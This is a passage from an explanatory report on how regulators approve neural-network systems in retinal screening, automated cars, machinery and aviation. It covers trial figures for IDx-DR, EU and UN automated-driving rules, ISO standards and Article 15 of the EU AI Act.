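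The device checks image quality before it attempts a diagnosis. Separate detectors check whether the four photographs show the right area and whether their focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. If the photographs fail these checks, the operator gets three attempts, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and gets three more. If those also fail, the device reports insufficient quality and gives no diagnosis. The table shows the results for the 852 people with a complete expert grading.

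| Device's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

The device gave a result for 96.1% of these people. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased people it detected, was 87.2%, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it cleared, was 90.7%. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model and differ slightly from the raw counts, partly because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients and corrected the specificity for this.

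The trial formally tested whether the device's sensitivity exceeded 75% and its specificity exceeded 77.5%, although Abràmoff and colleagues write that the device exceeded endpoints of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial shows convincingly that the device detects more than 75% of cases, but not that it detects more than 85%.

The value of declining to diagnose depends on what the clinic does next. If it refers all 33 people without a diagnosis to an eye specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88.0%) see one, but 23 visits are unnecessary. If it refers none of the 33, 173 (83.2%) do. Declining also affects some patients more than others. Of the 73 people whose results the researchers could not fully analyse, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the rest.

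The quality check resembles the four simple image measurements in the runway experiment more than a general OOD detector. It can reject a blurred photograph, but it accepts a sharp photograph of an unusual eye. There is a hint of this in the trial, where six of the eleven people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received the result "not detected". This was not an error under the intended use, which covers only retinopathy, but a patient could easily take the result as an all-clear. The trial excluded people with blurred vision or earlier retinal surgery, so its error rates do not apply to them.

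IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study and employed some of its authors. An outside company locked the device beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end, which makes the evidence stronger than that from a manufacturer's own test. The clinical setting also mattered, because a nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set with an easier reference standard and better photographs.

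Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in a flight control system, but the FDA could weigh the device's misses against existing care, in which fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case the first one missed, although the device could well miss the same case again. The device detected all 16 people with the most advanced form.

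The FDA used its De Novo procedure, which creates a new class of device and sets the controls that later products in the class must satisfy. The approval therefore gave other products for this one task a published route to follow, which the FAA's agreement with Collins did not do. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* records that a second system, EyeArt, gained clearance in 2020. It also records that IDx-DR's manufacturer assumes liability by contract and reports use in more than 1,000 clinics. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three further trials of a third system, with over 1,200 patients. Clinical trials remain the core of the evidence, but none of them covers every kind of unfamiliar input.

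### Planned updates and drift

A manufacturer that finds a weakness in a network already in service will want to retrain it. A significant change normally needs a new application, but the FDA can authorise certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

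The plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of an eye test might plan to add a second camera model and commit to releasing the new version only if its sensitivity on fresh test images stays above a stated limit. This is more flexible than the FAA's approach, under which each update needs its own assurance before use. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and testing still requires patients. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that their trial needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it.

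In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, warning that performance can decline when inputs in service drift from those used in development. It recommended that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control this risk describe their monitoring plans in the application. The draft does not specify an OOD detector or a detection rate, and it is unconfirmed whether the FDA has since finalized it.

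An eye clinic can easily spot some kinds of drift, such as a rise in rejected photographs. Missed cases are harder to spot because nobody re-examines patients with a negative result. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result (4.3%) had the disease. At that rate, a specialist who re-examined 1,000 such patients would find about 43 missed cases. This audit is more manageable than reviewing 100,000 images to find one miss by an aircraft's OOD detector.

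### Cars that pull over

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on the fact that a car in difficulty can usually stop. It came into force in January 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021), and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). An earlier version of UNECE's text explains that when the system reaches the edge of its ODD, it asks the driver to take over and suspends any film or game on the car's displays. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds, then performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

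*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, which cannot rely on a driver, in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. The manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD), and the vehicle must recognise the ODD's conditions, including rain, snow, fog, light and road markings. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving the ODD and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary, normally with a braking demand of at most 4 m/s². At that rate, a car stops from 50 km/h in 24 metres and from 130 km/h in 163 metres. The vehicle may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

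Some requirements are precise enough to test on a track. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/2β + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking deceleration, ρ the reaction time and τ the time that braking takes to build up. With β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, the formula gives 1.64 seconds for a closing speed of 60 km/h. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The formula defines correct behaviour once the system has detected the vehicle, but doesn't give the probability that the system will detect it.

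The Commission's term "operational safety" also covers hazards from missed or false detections, even when no part has failed, and the Commission expects the vehicle to handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations in its ODD. Lost cargo on the road is foreseeable, but a lorry carrying a load of working traffic lights on a clear day may not have occurred to anyone. That scene still lies inside the ODD, as the solar farm does. If a vehicle confidently misreads it, nothing prompts the vehicle to begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

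Pulling over to stop can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The fallback worked mechanically, but it relied on the same incorrect interpretation of the collision as the driving software. California suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers.

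### An audit instead of a bound

The EU rules combine these tests with an audit. The manufacturer sets out a safety concept, which is a structured explanation of the hazards and the measures against them. The approval authority examines this concept, makes spot checks and simulates faults. It also certifies the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes the company uses to find and correct safety problems. Afterwards, the manufacturer must collect data from vehicles in use and report relevant occurrences.

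In a footnote, the Commission suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the 3/n rule, about 30 million hours without a death would support that rate with 95% confidence. For most uses, the EU still limits a vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to the legal database Europalov. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year, they would need almost seven years to reach 30 million hours. Approval therefore has to rely on simulation, scenario tests and reasoning, because it comes long before direct evidence for the target could exist. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the registration limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*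 (2026). Cars being parked this way move slowly and can stop almost at once.

New UN rules extend this approach to automated driving in general. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the binding text, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A parallel text, the global technical regulation, is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide for themselves how to use it.

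According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, mainly through a safety case, an argument that links each safety claim to evidence. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), said the rules depend more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise finds no single performance threshold in the draft template. Manufacturers therefore have room to argue for an OOD detector, but auditors have no number to hold them to.

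Despite the shared drafting, the US has no advance federal approval, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Driverless taxis in US cities are therefore weak evidence of what an approving authority would accept. No federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force in May 2026, though the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) asked for public comments on the template. China has chosen a mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and also includes a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

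The car industry's most direct treatment of OOD inputs is in ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024. It adapts to AI both ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed. ISO/PAS 8800 treats a difference between the training data and the data met in operation as a possible cause of dangerous output. Under it, developers should define the inputs the system may receive, argue that their data represent those inputs, and check that argument against experience in the field. OOD detection is one of several measures they can use, along with redundancy and monitoring, and no detection rate is required. For cars, a detector is therefore at step 3 of acceptance, and the audited safety case around it is at step 1.

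### Machines and the general AI rules

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to prevent in a factory than on a road because the factory's owner can control the surroundings. Fences keep most people out of a robot's cell, and lamps keep the light constant. The robot can also stop within a fraction of a second. But manufacturers have little guidance on using a neural network as the safety function itself, for instance to recognise a person in a camera image and stop the robot.

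ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, explains why. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I. Class II also needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is enough for Class III. The report separately considers how the system uses the AI, from making safety decisions to having no influence on safety. A small network with a few bounded inputs might reach Class II, but a large network that processes camera images and alone determines when a robot stops is much harder to place in that class.

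The report discusses drift and unfamiliar inputs, and its remedies are familiar from aviation: a supervisor that keeps outputs within safe limits, a switch to a conventional function, and several diverse components. It contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have three parts, with requirements, guidance and worked examples. It was still in preparation at the end of 2025, and it is unconfirmed whether it has been published since.

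From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers will have to clarify whether this includes a network whose weights are frozen before sale.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers many kinds of product, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and address adversarial inputs as part of cybersecurity. The article does not mention OOD inputs by name or set an error rate. An unfamiliar input reasonably counts as an inconsistency in the environment, but an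 assessor would find it hard to measure whether a system is "as resilient as possible".

The 2026 amendments postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission must take its content into account when it writes rules for those sectors. Negotiators also discussed treating machinery this way, but it is unconfirmed whether the final text does so.

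Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, much as with a published means of compliance in aviation. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and no standard for accuracy and robustness is confirmed to have been cited. Manufacturers therefore still have to argue directly from the wording of Article 15.

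### Why one field approves what another does not

The table compares the fields. The machinery figure is for the strictest safety functions commonly used on machines.

| Field | Tolerated failure rate | Human or safe stop | Monitoring after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | No general limit; the approved device missed about 13% of cases | Device can decline and a specialist can examine the eye | Reports of harm; plans for drift recommended |
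| Automated cars | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative | Car can usually stop within seconds | Mandatory data collection and reporting |
| Machinery | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | Machine can usually stop at once | Mostly accident reports and inspections |
| Airliners | About 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Pilots can take over, but the aircraft cannot stop in flight | Mandatory and long established |

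The tolerated rate explains why an eye test can pass with an error rate that no aircraft could have. It explains the difference between cars and aircraft less well, because aviation's allowance for all catastrophic failure conditions together is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same number as the Commission's target for deaths in automated vehicles. The main difference is that car authorities accept a broad argument about the whole vehicle, while aviation authorities divide the allowance among the parts and ask for evidence on each.

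Monitoring explains even less, since aviation investigates problems in service at least as thoroughly as any other field. It makes approval easier where early errors do limited harm, because the manufacturer can learn from them. If a failure would destroy an airliner, the first useful report could come only after a crash.

Much of the gap between cars and aircraft exists because a car can stop safely. A car that recognises fog can pull over, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Machinery can stop more easily than a car, but a neural network that uses cameras to protect workers still has no well-established route to approval, because the network would decide when to stop. If it overlooks a worker, it won't trigger the brakes, and the same holds for a car's network that overlooks a pedestrian.

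What an authority compares a network with seems to explain acceptance in all four fields better. The FDA could compare IDx-DR with specialists who miss many cases and with patients who are never examined. Car authorities compare automated vehicles with human drivers, who also overlook pedestrians. A camera that protects workers competes with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when anything interrupts them. Engineers know the light curtain's failure rate well. A network in an aircraft has to meet a standard written for conventional equipment, and the FAA rejects comparison with a pilot.

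This explanation is an inference, and four fields are too few to rule out the severity of the possible harm as the explanation instead. A system that finds the runway for small aircraft whose pilots now land by eye would provide an easier test. If an authority approved one without an error bound for unfamiliar scenes because it misjudged fewer approaches than those pilots do, the comparison with pilots would have mattered more than the lack of a safe way to stop.
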